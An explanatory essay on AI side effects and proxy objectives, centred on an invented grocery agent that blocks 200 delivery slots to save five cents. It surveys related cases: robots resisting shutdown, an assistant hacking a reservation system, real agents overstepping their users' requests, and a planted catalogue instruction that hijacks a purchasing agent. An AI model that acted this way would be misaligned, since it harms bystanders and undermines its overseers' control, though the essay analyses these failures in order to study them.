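# Small goals, large side effects: the grocery-delivery thought experiment and its relatives

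## The grocery-delivery case and the terms it needs

The grocery-delivery case is a thought experiment about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools and online accounts instead of only answering questions. A user asks an agent to have groceries delivered at the lowest price. The agent finds a way to save a few cents by spoiling the evening for a couple of hundred strangers, and it goes ahead. The case belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It isolates one type of failure, in which an agent competently follows a harmless instruction but makes other people worse off.

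This illustrative case uses invented figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose the groceries are worth $60 to the user, and the user's district has 200 delivery slots for the evening, one for each household that wants a delivery. Under Plan A, the agent books one slot and pays $42.10. Reserving slots is free before checkout, and the shop's pricing software takes five cents off a late order once the district has no free slots. Under Plan B, the agent therefore reserves all 200 slots, checks out at $42.05, and releases the other 199 too late for anyone to use them. Those 199 households each lose about $10 because they have to go to the shop or put together a makeshift dinner, for a total loss of about $1,990.

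To score a plan, the agent subtracts what the user pays from what the groceries are worth.

| Plan | User pays | Agent's score | Loss to other households | Score minus that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| Plan A: take one slot | $42.10 | 17.90 | $0 | 17.90 |
| Plan B: take all 200 slots | $42.05 | 17.95 | $1,990 | −1,972.05 |

The agent ranks plans only by score, so Plan B comes first, by five cents. If we add up dollars across everyone affected, Plan B is far worse than leaving the user without groceries.

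*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same logic in general terms. It argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else, and that an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". In the grocery case, leaving the other households out of the formula is enough to make the agent indifferent to them.

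### Agent, principal, objective

An agent, in the general sense, is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes the autonomy of such systems to their ability to devise a sequence of actions for a given goal without human intervention. Plan B depends on that ability. The user never mentioned slots, and a script that always books the first free one would not have found the discount.

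The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the user. Lawyers who write about agents and principals often worry about disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The grocery agent, by contrast, saves its user as much money as possible, and more of this kind of loyalty would not have prevented the harm to the neighbours.

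The objective is the quantity the agent uses to rank its possible plans. Here, it is the value of the groceries minus their cost. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "standard model" for giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it optimise. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises his complaint as the claim that no objective a human writes down ever quite captures what people want.

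Giving the grocery agent a formula is a simplification, since today's agents usually get their instructions in sentences. But sentences leave things out too. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes an instruction as an "imperfect proxy" for what the user intends. A complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint and expectation, which would defeat the purpose of asking in plain language.

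A proxy objective stands in for what the principal wants but leaves some of it out. The grocery user presumably wanted a cheap delivery by ordinary means. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a designer who formalises "perform task X" often should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes side effects as arising where designers leave out features that look irrelevant but turn out to be important. The number of slots an order ties up is one such feature. Price is a good guide to what the user wants when the agent can book only one slot, but not when it can book 200.

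### Side effects and externalities

In AI safety, a side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of the goal it was given. Programmers use the term more broadly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that, for them, a program has a side effect whenever it changes something outside itself, for instance by ordering a product or charging a card. The delivery is a side effect under that definition, but in AI safety it is the goal, and the side effect is the empty booking page that everyone else in the district sees that evening.

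Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by several properties. Plan B's side effect is avoidable, because Plan A achieves the same delivery for five cents more. It is irreversible, because a Tuesday evening slot can't be used once the evening has passed. It also doesn't interfere with the task. They consider side effects of this last kind typically difficult to identify at design time, which makes sense because a test that checks whether the groceries arrived and what they cost would rate Plan B slightly above Plan A.

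An externality is a side effect that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The 199 households are not parties to the sale between the user and the shop, and the $42.05 includes none of their $1,990. If the agent had deleted the user's saved shopping list before checking out, that would have been a side effect but not an externality, because the user is a party to the sale. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as only a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which is what matters, because there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

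Plan B involves both the proxy problem and the externality, so the two are easy to confuse. If the user would be appalled to learn how the agent saved the five cents, the objective was a bad description of what they wanted. But a different user might not care about the neighbours at all. The objective would then fit exactly, with no gap between the agent and its principal, and the households would lose just as much. The case assumes the first kind of user, which seems a safe assumption for a saving of five cents. Still, learning more about what the user wants would not protect the households from the second kind.

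Local optimisation means choosing the plan that is best by the agent's own narrow measure, without counting costs that fall on others. It has little to do with the "local optimum" of mathematics, which is a point that beats its immediate neighbours but may be far from the best available. Plan B is the best plan available by the agent's objective, and is local only because that objective leaves out costs to others.

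### Optimising, erring and obeying a harmful order

The grocery agent can cause this harm without malice. An agent that aimed at harm would score Plan B higher for stranding 199 households, but the grocery agent would score it 17.95 whether those households lost $10 each or had never wanted a delivery. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to save money on a phone plan and cancels the plan, and comments, "This isn't malicious behavior." Economists have modelled the same possibility. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) notes that an AI whose preferences differ from its user's can cause harm even when it is "essentially benign".

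The agent in the thought experiment doesn't make a mistake, either. Winstand's *I read the r/openclaw garlic thread so you don’t have to* retells a real mistake with groceries, which a user of the agent software OpenClaw described on Reddit. After about three months of successful grocery runs, the agent ordered two kilograms of garlic when the user wanted two heads. The likely explanation is that the shop's page defaulted to kilograms and nobody looked at the basket before checkout. The order was a failure by any objective one could plausibly ascribe to that agent, because it cost more than it should have and wasn't what the user wanted.

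Jones and colleagues distinguish general mistakes from goal-directed harm, and the distinction fits the two grocery stories well. In a general mistake, the agent understands what the user wants but bungles the execution, for example by clicking Delete instead of Save. They expect gains in capability to remove most errors of that kind. Plan B is different because it depends on a discount that a weak agent would never discover and a strong one would reliably find. A more capable agent may well be a better judge of what its user would mind, but this helps only if the agent uses that judgement when it ranks plans.

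*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind report (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), separates "mistakes" from "misalignment" by what the system knows. An agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance makes a mistake. An agent that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent is misaligned, although Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of knowing is very expansive. Under this distinction, Plan B could be either a mistake or misalignment. The agent may model slots and prices but not households, and so cause harm unknowingly. Or it may correctly forecast all 199 spoiled evenings and give them no weight.

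The agent picks Plan B in both versions. In this respect, the grocery case differs from some of the examples used by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who trace side effects largely to incomplete knowledge. In one example, self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to hit obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Developers later solved the problem by adding the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. This worked because the car's objective already favoured getting to the destination. If developers added the 199 households to the grocery agent's model of the world, its forecast would improve, but Plan B would still be five cents ahead.

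A third possibility is that the agent does harm because somebody tells it to. Shah and colleagues call it "misuse" when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Suppose a rival shop sent an agent to block every delivery slot in the district. OWASP's catalogue of automated threats to websites lists this sort of attack as *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, defined as using up a stock of goods or services without ever completing the purchase. The agent's bookings could be almost the same as those in Plan B, but its instructions would be different. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) likewise divides the harms that agents cause by whether the operator is benign or malicious.

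That difference matters in practice because a developer can train a model to refuse a request to sabotage a shop, or screen such requests out. A filter wouldn't catch the request for cheap groceries, because nothing in it is objectionable. Schneier on Security makes the same point about the whole class of cases, in which the instructions were fine.

An agent can also cause harm by following instructions from someone other than its user. In a scenario from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page that contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at twenty per cent above the market price before the monthly review. The fault there was following an instruction from the wrong source, whereas the grocery agent followed its user's instruction and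 no one had tampered with it.

### Five cents against $1,990

The loss in the grocery case is 39,800 times the gain. The small gain matters as much as the large loss because it removes a defence the user might otherwise offer. If Plan B saved the user $3,000, one could at least argue that the saving justified the neighbours' inconvenience, but hardly anyone would argue that for five cents. The agent, however, considers only which plan scores higher, so it would choose Plan B to save five cents just as it would to save $3,000.

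An agent's side effects are easier to notice when the loss falls on its own user. The phone customer whose agent cancels the plan will find out as soon as the phone stops working. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a report that OpenAI's Operator agent bought $31.43 worth of groceries for a user who had asked only for a price comparison. That charge also fell on the user, who could see what the agent had done and complain. In the grocery-delivery case, the user gets a cheap order on time and has no complaint, and the loss falls on 199 other households. Each of them sees a full booking page, which happens on busy evenings anyway, and has little reason to suspect an agent. Even a victim who notices something may be unable to find out who is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that slows an online service for its other users with millions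 of queries an hour. The provider can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

Other examples share only some of these features. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that minimises travel time will drive fast through puddles and soak pedestrians. The passenger again gains a little while outsiders are harmed, though wet clothes are a modest loss. The nearest real event may be one at a gym in Australia. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a class, and the assistant removed a stranger from the list. An outsider was harmed here too, but the loss was about as large as the man's gain, whereas the harm in the grocery case is far greater than the benefit.

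## Older and newer thought experiments of the same kind

Stories about commands that go wrong are much older than computers, and since the 1980s writers on AI have added stories about machines. The grocery-delivery case has something in common with each of these stories, but they differ in whether the goal has an end, how drastic the action is, who suffers from it, how much the agent gains, and whether the agent needs superhuman abilities.

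### Wishes granted as worded

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and soon his bread, his wine and his daughter did. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, read the myth as a story about language as well as greed. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but he could not have listed in advance every restriction his wish needed.

The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and the broom floods the house. The apprentice has a finite task in mind, but his order includes no stopping point. Raghavan and Schneier's other example, the golem of Prague, has the same defect, since it protects its community so ceaselessly that somebody has to stop it. The grocery agent does stop after it checks out and releases the slots, but by then the other households have lost their evening, so a stopping rule, which would have prevented the flood, would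 not help them.

A genie, in Raghavan and Schneier's sense, grants a wish literally, and the wisher regrets the result. That regret is useful because it is how the wisher learns that something went wrong, as Midas does at his next meal. The old stories are a poor guide to the grocery-delivery case in this respect, because the harm falls on strangers and the user never finds out.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offers a closer match in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky, 1984). He cites the sorcerer's apprentice, Faust and W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* as warnings against letting a servant choose the means, whether or not we programmed the servant ourselves. He argues that the more methods we leave open, the more we expose ourselves to accidents that we may notice too late. Midas's wish was harmful in itself, because a man who turns everything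 to gold can't eat, whereas a cheap delivery is harmless and the harm came entirely from the method, which the user had left to the agent.

### Machines that take over resources

Minsky is also usually credited with a story about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that is asked to prove the conjecture and turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. In a more modest version, the AI takes over only the Earth's resources. The attribution is uncertain, and the entry calls Minsky a possible source. There is better evidence that he made a similar remark about chess. In a recollection reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalls him saying around 1990 that a machine trying to play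 perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Minsky's machine seizes resources because it judges the available computers inadequate, but they turned out to be adequate for this problem. An objective that rewards only a proof would still give no weight to the people using the rest of the hardware. The thought experiment works just as well with any conjecture that remains open.

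Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals, such as playing chess and solving problems in number theory, give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as computers. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008, illustrates the thesis with a chess robot. An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that even those could be harmful. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it resists being switched off. More hardware and energy would improve its results, so it breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources, with no particular concern for who gets hurt.

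The chess robot's goal is open-ended. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's argument, gives the robot a utility function (the numerical score it gives to outcomes) that rewards winning as many games as possible. In his talk, Omohundro distinguishes this robot from one whose score is an internal count of games won, which could stop playing chess and simply increase the count. The harmful chess robot, like the grocery agent, does the job it was built for.

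The best-known open-ended goal is making paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom later describes a well-meaning team of programmers who create such a machine by mistake, and it transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that paperclips suit the argument because nobody is likely to build such a system and because people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

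Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is meant to make as many paperclips as possible, so it always gains by building one more factory. In the grocery case, Plan B can gain at most five cents, and the agent secures that once the district has no free slots. Reserving a 201st slot in the next district would add nothing to its score. Bostrom's case therefore shows how harm can grow without limit, but it is less help in understanding why an agent with a small, finite errand would harm anyone at all.

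### A cup of coffee and a vase

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Stuart Russell imagines a similar errand, in which a robot's sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. It has this incentive even though nobody programmed it with a survival instinct, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off.

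In Russell's 2019 version, as *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) summarises it, the robot kills everyone in the coffee shop who stands between it and the purchase. These people are simply in the way, whereas people in the 2016 version are a threat because they might stop the robot. That makes the 2019 version closer to the grocery case, where the 199 households aren't trying to stop the agent but want delivery slots that Plan B uses up. Researchers dispute whether a real coffee robot would have reason to go to such lengths, but the example clearly shows an agent taking extreme action for a goal as small as one cup of coffee.

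In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The example involves neither a threat nor a struggle over resources, but they write that the robot will probably knock the vase over if the designer rewards it only for moving the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible.

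The vase example is the simplest of these cases and isolates indifference best. The robot needs no plan for self-preservation and no exceptional intelligence. It breaks the vase because its reward doesn't account for the vase. But the example doesn't include an outsider. The vase presumably belongs to the owner of the room, so the person who set the task bears the loss and can see the damage. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues address this gap by pointing out that an effect may be good for one agent and bad for another. They want an agent to consider other people's wellbeing and continued ability to act, both of which are reduced when a household can't book a grocery delivery.

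### Ordinary requests to a capable assistant

These machines all act on their own, but Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* begins with a system that only answers questions. The system is a language model with no wants and no memory, and it can think for the equivalent of about ten human seconds at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run whatever code came back.

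The user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had. The program might have crashed, placed a dozen orders, or sent thousands of emails. In the worst case, copies of the program begin to coordinate and improve one another until together they form a dangerous agent, although the original model never had a goal of becoming one. The model answered with this program because training had made it good at finding effective answers, and building an agent is an effective way to get many things done.

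Veedrac's story separates the search for an effective plan from the power to carry it out, which the other thought experiments combine, and puts a cautious person between the two. A grocery agent with a shopping account has no such person, because the user delegated the errand to avoid reviewing each step. However, the catastrophic branch of Veedrac's story requires much stronger assumptions than the grocery case. The model must have better intuition than any human who has ever lived, and the programs must then organise themselves without human help.

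Anca Dragan gave another such thought experiment in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), a talk from her time working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant for a restaurant reservation. The restaurant is full, so the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with one in the user's name. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up. In Australia, a man's AI assistant did much the same to a stranger on a gym waitlist.

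Dragan's main concern is the user's thumbs up. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this user is rewarding something they would condemn if they could see it. The grocery user would also give a good rating, because they see only a punctual and slightly cheaper order. Training on such ratings could not teach the agent to avoid harming the neighbours, and might teach it to harm them.

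Dragan thinks an assistant clever enough to break into a booking system would probably know that people would object. Around 2015, Dragan worried about a robot with orders to clean a room that contains a carefully built house of cards, because no robot then had the common sense to leave it standing. By 2024, Google's model Gemini could infer that the owner probably cared about it. The remaining problem, on this view, is that developers don't know how to turn what the model knows into what it optimises. Raghavan and Schneier are more sceptical, and write that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context of a request.

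Dragan's own evidence suggests that both are partly right. A model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it didn't. It had the relevant knowledge, but how it used that knowledge depended on the wording of the question. The reservation example works whether or not the agent foresees the harm, just as the grocery agent picks Plan B whether or not it foresees the spoiled evenings.

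### The cases side by side

| Case | Goal | Action | Who bears the harm | Gain | Abilities beyond a human's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas | Open-ended | Turns food and family to gold | Midas and his daughter | Unlimited gold | Yes, by magic |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Bounded in intention, endless as ordered | Floods a house | The household | A chore saved | Magic, but no great intelligence |
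| Riemann machine | Bounded: one proof | Takes over a planet or more | Everyone | A better chance of a proof | Yes |
| Chess robot | Open-ended | Steals resources, resists shutdown | Anyone in its way | More games won | Yes, for the worst actions |
| Paperclip maximiser | Open-ended | Converts Earth, then space | Everyone | More paperclips | Yes |
| Coffee robot | Bounded: one cup | Disables its off switch or kills | People who might interfere or are in the way | A better chance of coffee | Not for the basic logic |
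| Vase | Bounded: one box | Breaks a vase | Presumably the owner | A slightly easier path | No |
| Veedrac's question-answerer | A deadline, but no fixed amount | Anything from unwanted orders to catastrophe | Strangers, or everyone | More paperclips by tomorrow | Yes |
| Restaurant reservation | Bounded: one table | Cancels one booking | Another party of diners | A table for the evening | No |
| Grocery delivery | Bounded: one delivery | Blocks 200 slots | 199 households | Five cents | No |

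Only the last two cases combine a finite errand, ordinary abilities and harm that falls entirely on strangers. They differ in how the gain compares with the loss. In the table case, one party gets the table and another loses it, so if both wanted it about equally, the assistant has moved a benefit from one to the other. The grocery agent destroys about $1,990 of value to gain five cents. In that respect it most resembles the vase case, where the robot would also break something for almost no gain, though the grocery agent's harm falls on 199 people who aren't present.

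The table also shows why a fix for one case may not work for another. A limit on the number of paperclips would make Bostrom's goal finite, but the grocery task already has a limit. Better communication between Midas and the gods would have saved his daughter, but if the user didn't mind taking the other diners' table, better communication would do less to help those diners.

### What a thought experiment can establish

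A thought experiment of this kind can prove that an objective permits a behaviour. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a debate in which Russell makes the strictest form of this claim using a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of situations, available actions, the chances of what follows, and rewards. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

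In this example, the reward for coffee is 1, and the human switches the robot off with probability *p*. The robot can press a button that always switches the human off, with no penalty for pressing it. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a million. If the designer subtracts a penalty *c* for switching off a human, pressing yields 1 − *c*, which is better only if *c* is smaller than *p*. The first robot presses the button because its designer left out this penalty, not because it hates humans or wants to live.

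Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation", and the observation itself is beyond dispute. It also refutes the claim that a harmless goal guarantees harmless behaviour, since one counterexample is enough. But the inventor of a thought experiment chooses the options. Russell supplied a button that works on humans, and the grocery case needs a shop whose pricing software rewards an empty booking page. Neither example shows how often such options exist in the world, whether a real system would find them, or whether that system ranks its plans by so narrow a measure.

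Omohundro tries to close part of this gap by arguing that sufficiently powerful systems will come to behave like maximisers of a utility function. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using time and energy without improving its position, so a self-improving system would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which makes the same argument, predicts that AI systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

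Even if that is right, we learn little from it about what the utility function contains. An agent that ranks plans by its score minus the loss to other households is just as consistent as the grocery agent, and it chooses Plan A. Consistency is therefore no reason to expect that a designer will leave the neighbours out. Omohundro defines a drive conditionally, as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. How often something does contradict it depends on how people build and train these systems.

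Amodei and colleagues had a related worry, that extreme scenarios about misspecified goals in superintelligent machines invite imprecise speculation. They thought practical problems with existing techniques were usually a better way to discuss accidents. Their alternative, the vase, is also a thought experiment, and it is no better than the extreme scenarios as evidence of how often accidents happen. Its advantage is that researchers can build the room and see what the robot does.

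Dragan identifies the assumption that matters most for the large-scale cases, which is that a system can pursue a wrong goal coherently in situations unlike those it met in training. Without that capability, which researchers can test for, a wrong goal would not become a serious danger. Raghavan and Schneier likewise propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person really meant. Such a measure could show how often agents fail in the way the old stories describe, but it would also have to account for people other than the user. If the grocery user doesn't care about the neighbours, Plan B is what that user meant, and the coefficient would be zero.

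## Proxy objectives: why small measured gains can outweigh large unmeasured losses

If an agent has found a plan like B, its choice depends on the weights in its objective. (Whether small errands offer such plans, and whether agents find them, is a separate question.) An objective that adds up several quantities gives each one a weight, and leaving a quantity out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The neighbours' loss therefore enters the grocery agent's score as 0 × $1,990, which is zero and would still be zero if the loss were $1,990,000. The saving enters as 1 × $0.05, so Plan B scores higher and the agent chooses it.

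Amodei and colleagues follow this logic when they warn of major disruptions for a tiny advantage. They expect such disruptions to be harmful on average because the world already partly reflects what people want, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make it worse than better. Evening delivery slots exist because households want them, and an agent that rearranges the bookings without regard to those households has far more ways to disrupt their evening than to improve it.

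Indifference alone doesn't explain why the agent takes all 200 slots and not, say, 30. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, supplies the missing step. When an objective depends on only *k* of *n* variables, he writes, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Changing a variable outside the objective doesn't itself lower the optimiser's score, so if the change helps with something inside the objective, the optimiser will push it as far as it continues to help. The number of slots left for other households is such a variable, and the discount appears only when that number reaches zero. The word "often" allows for exceptions such as the colour of the delivery van, which the agent leaves alone because it has no effect on the price.

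### How small a weight would be enough

Suppose the agent now subtracts the neighbours' loss, multiplied by a weight *w*. Plan A still scores 17.90, and Plan B scores 17.95 − 1,990*w*. Plan A scores higher when 1,990*w* exceeds 0.05, which means *w* is above 1/39,800.

| Weight on the neighbours' loss | Score of Plan A | Score of Plan B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 17.95 | Plan B |
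| 1/39,800 | 17.90 | 17.90 | Tie |
| 1/1,000 | 17.90 | 15.96 | Plan A |
| 1/100 | 17.90 | −1.95 | Plan A |
| 1 | 17.90 | −1,972.05 | Plan A |

An agent that valued a neighbour's dollar at a thousandth of its user's dollar would be extremely selfish by human standards, but it would still leave the delivery slots alone.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include weights of this kind, called "caring coefficients", in an agent's reward. Setting the coefficient for other people to zero gives the oblivious agent again. In one example close to the grocery case, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for a whole shift, long after it last needed the tool, while others can't finish their work. They also consider a reward that counts only whoever ends up worst off. Under that rule, the harm of Plan B is one household's $10, so the coefficient would have to exceed 1/200, which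 is still small but about 200 times the earlier threshold. How an objective combines harms across people therefore matters a good deal when many people each lose a little.

A weight that is safe in this case may not be safe in others. The agent accepts a loss to others whenever the loss is smaller than its own gain divided by *w*. With a weight of one half, it will impose at most two dollars of harm for each dollar it saves. Since the user's whole bill is $42.10, the total harm can never reach $84.20. With a weight of 1/39,000, the agent would choose Plan A here but would still impose up to about $1.6 million of harm if that made the groceries free. With a weight of zero, there is no limit. If a designer lists a harm but weights it somewhat too low, the harm still has a known limit, so the greater danger comes from harms that nobody listed. The weight also applies only to the loss the agent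 forecasts, so even a weight of one will not protect anyone if the agent fails to foresee the spoiled evenings.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, turns this reasoning into a theorem. In their model, the state of the world consists of *L* attributes, and a person wants more of each. A resource limit prevents all the attributes from rising together. The person can't change the world directly, so they give a robot a proxy objective that covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the limit allows.

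Their example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 5 on each attribute, for a utility of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the system scores highest by raising both to about 7.07 and letting the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

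Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute inside the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable, but the main theorem identifies when it isn't. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below it if some attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, at each level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually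 make this condition true. It holds if the extra utility from each attribute, relative to the resources used, tends to zero as the attribute increases, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and raising any of them always uses some minimum amount of resources.

The grocery case meets some of these conditions. The user wants a low price and, assuming Plan B would appal them, also wants the neighbours left in peace, but the proxy covers only the price. The two goals conflict because of the shop's pricing rule, not because of real scarcity. The delivery uses one slot, and the other 199 serve only to trigger the discount. The number of slots left for others does fall to its minimum of zero.

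The example fails the condition about how far things can fall, because the damage stops at $1,990 once all 199 households have been harmed. The agent also stops there, since it has no further discount to win. The theorem's unlimited losses therefore can't occur here, though the outcome is still far worse than if the agent had done nothing. The model also contains only one person, so when the user doesn't care about the neighbours, the theorem applies only if "utility" means the welfare of the whole district.

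### What would restore the guarantee

The paper proves that the robot becomes useful again if it holds every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the grocery district, this would mean leaving the other households' slots as they were, and Plan A would win. It is hard to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has written down, but impact penalties are meant to do this.

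Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this doesn't achieve much, because the robot might gain an infinitesimal amount on the proxy while taking an arbitrarily large amount from something else. The only safe response is then to switch it off immediately and get nothing. This worst case is the closest thing in the model to Plan B. Switching off the grocery agent would give 0, which is better than Plan B's −1,972.05 but gives up Plan A's 17.90.

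Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning it never reduces an attribute without putting the freed resources into the proxy. The person then chooses a proxy that covers the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one takes. Small changes that raise this proxy also raise the person's utility. As long as the robot moves slowly enough for the person to keep updating the proxy, utility rises at each step, at least until the most important attributes matter equally. If the robot also holds everything outside the proxy constant, and the person chooses suitable proxies, the process converges on the best possible state.

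Efficiency would not necessarily rule out Plan B, because if the discount is available only to late orders, spoiling the evenings does save five cents. But Plan B is one large step that the agent completes in an evening, and the user sees only the receipt afterwards, so nobody has an occasion to update the proxy.

### Goodhart's law

In the theorem, the proxy leaves something out. A proxy can also fail because it merely correlates with the goal, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's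 Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, each of which could affect a grocery agent.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the agent estimates the final bill at fifty shops and picks the lowest. That shop is probably cheap, but the agent has probably also underestimated its bill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of this effect for independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors vary as much as the real differences between shops, a basket that looks $4 cheaper than average will on average be $2 cheaper. The user saves less than the agent estimated but is still better off. In this model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score, so noise of this kind can't account for Plan B.

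In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, price stops being a good guide once the grocery agent books 200 slots. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this type is harder to anticipate than the regressional type because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. Tests of the grocery agent on orders that used one, two or three slots would not have revealed the problem.

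In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose the shop lowers its prices on quiet evenings, when drivers arrive on time. A user who wants the delivery on time could sensibly tell the agent to choose the cheapest evening. But if the agent applies a voucher to a busy evening instead, the price falls and the driver is just as late.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. If shops learn that agents compare headline prices, they can lower those prices and add a fee at checkout. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In Plan B, the grocery agent is the adversary from the shop's point of view. A full booking page normally means 200 customers, but the agent fills it with reservations it will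 never use.

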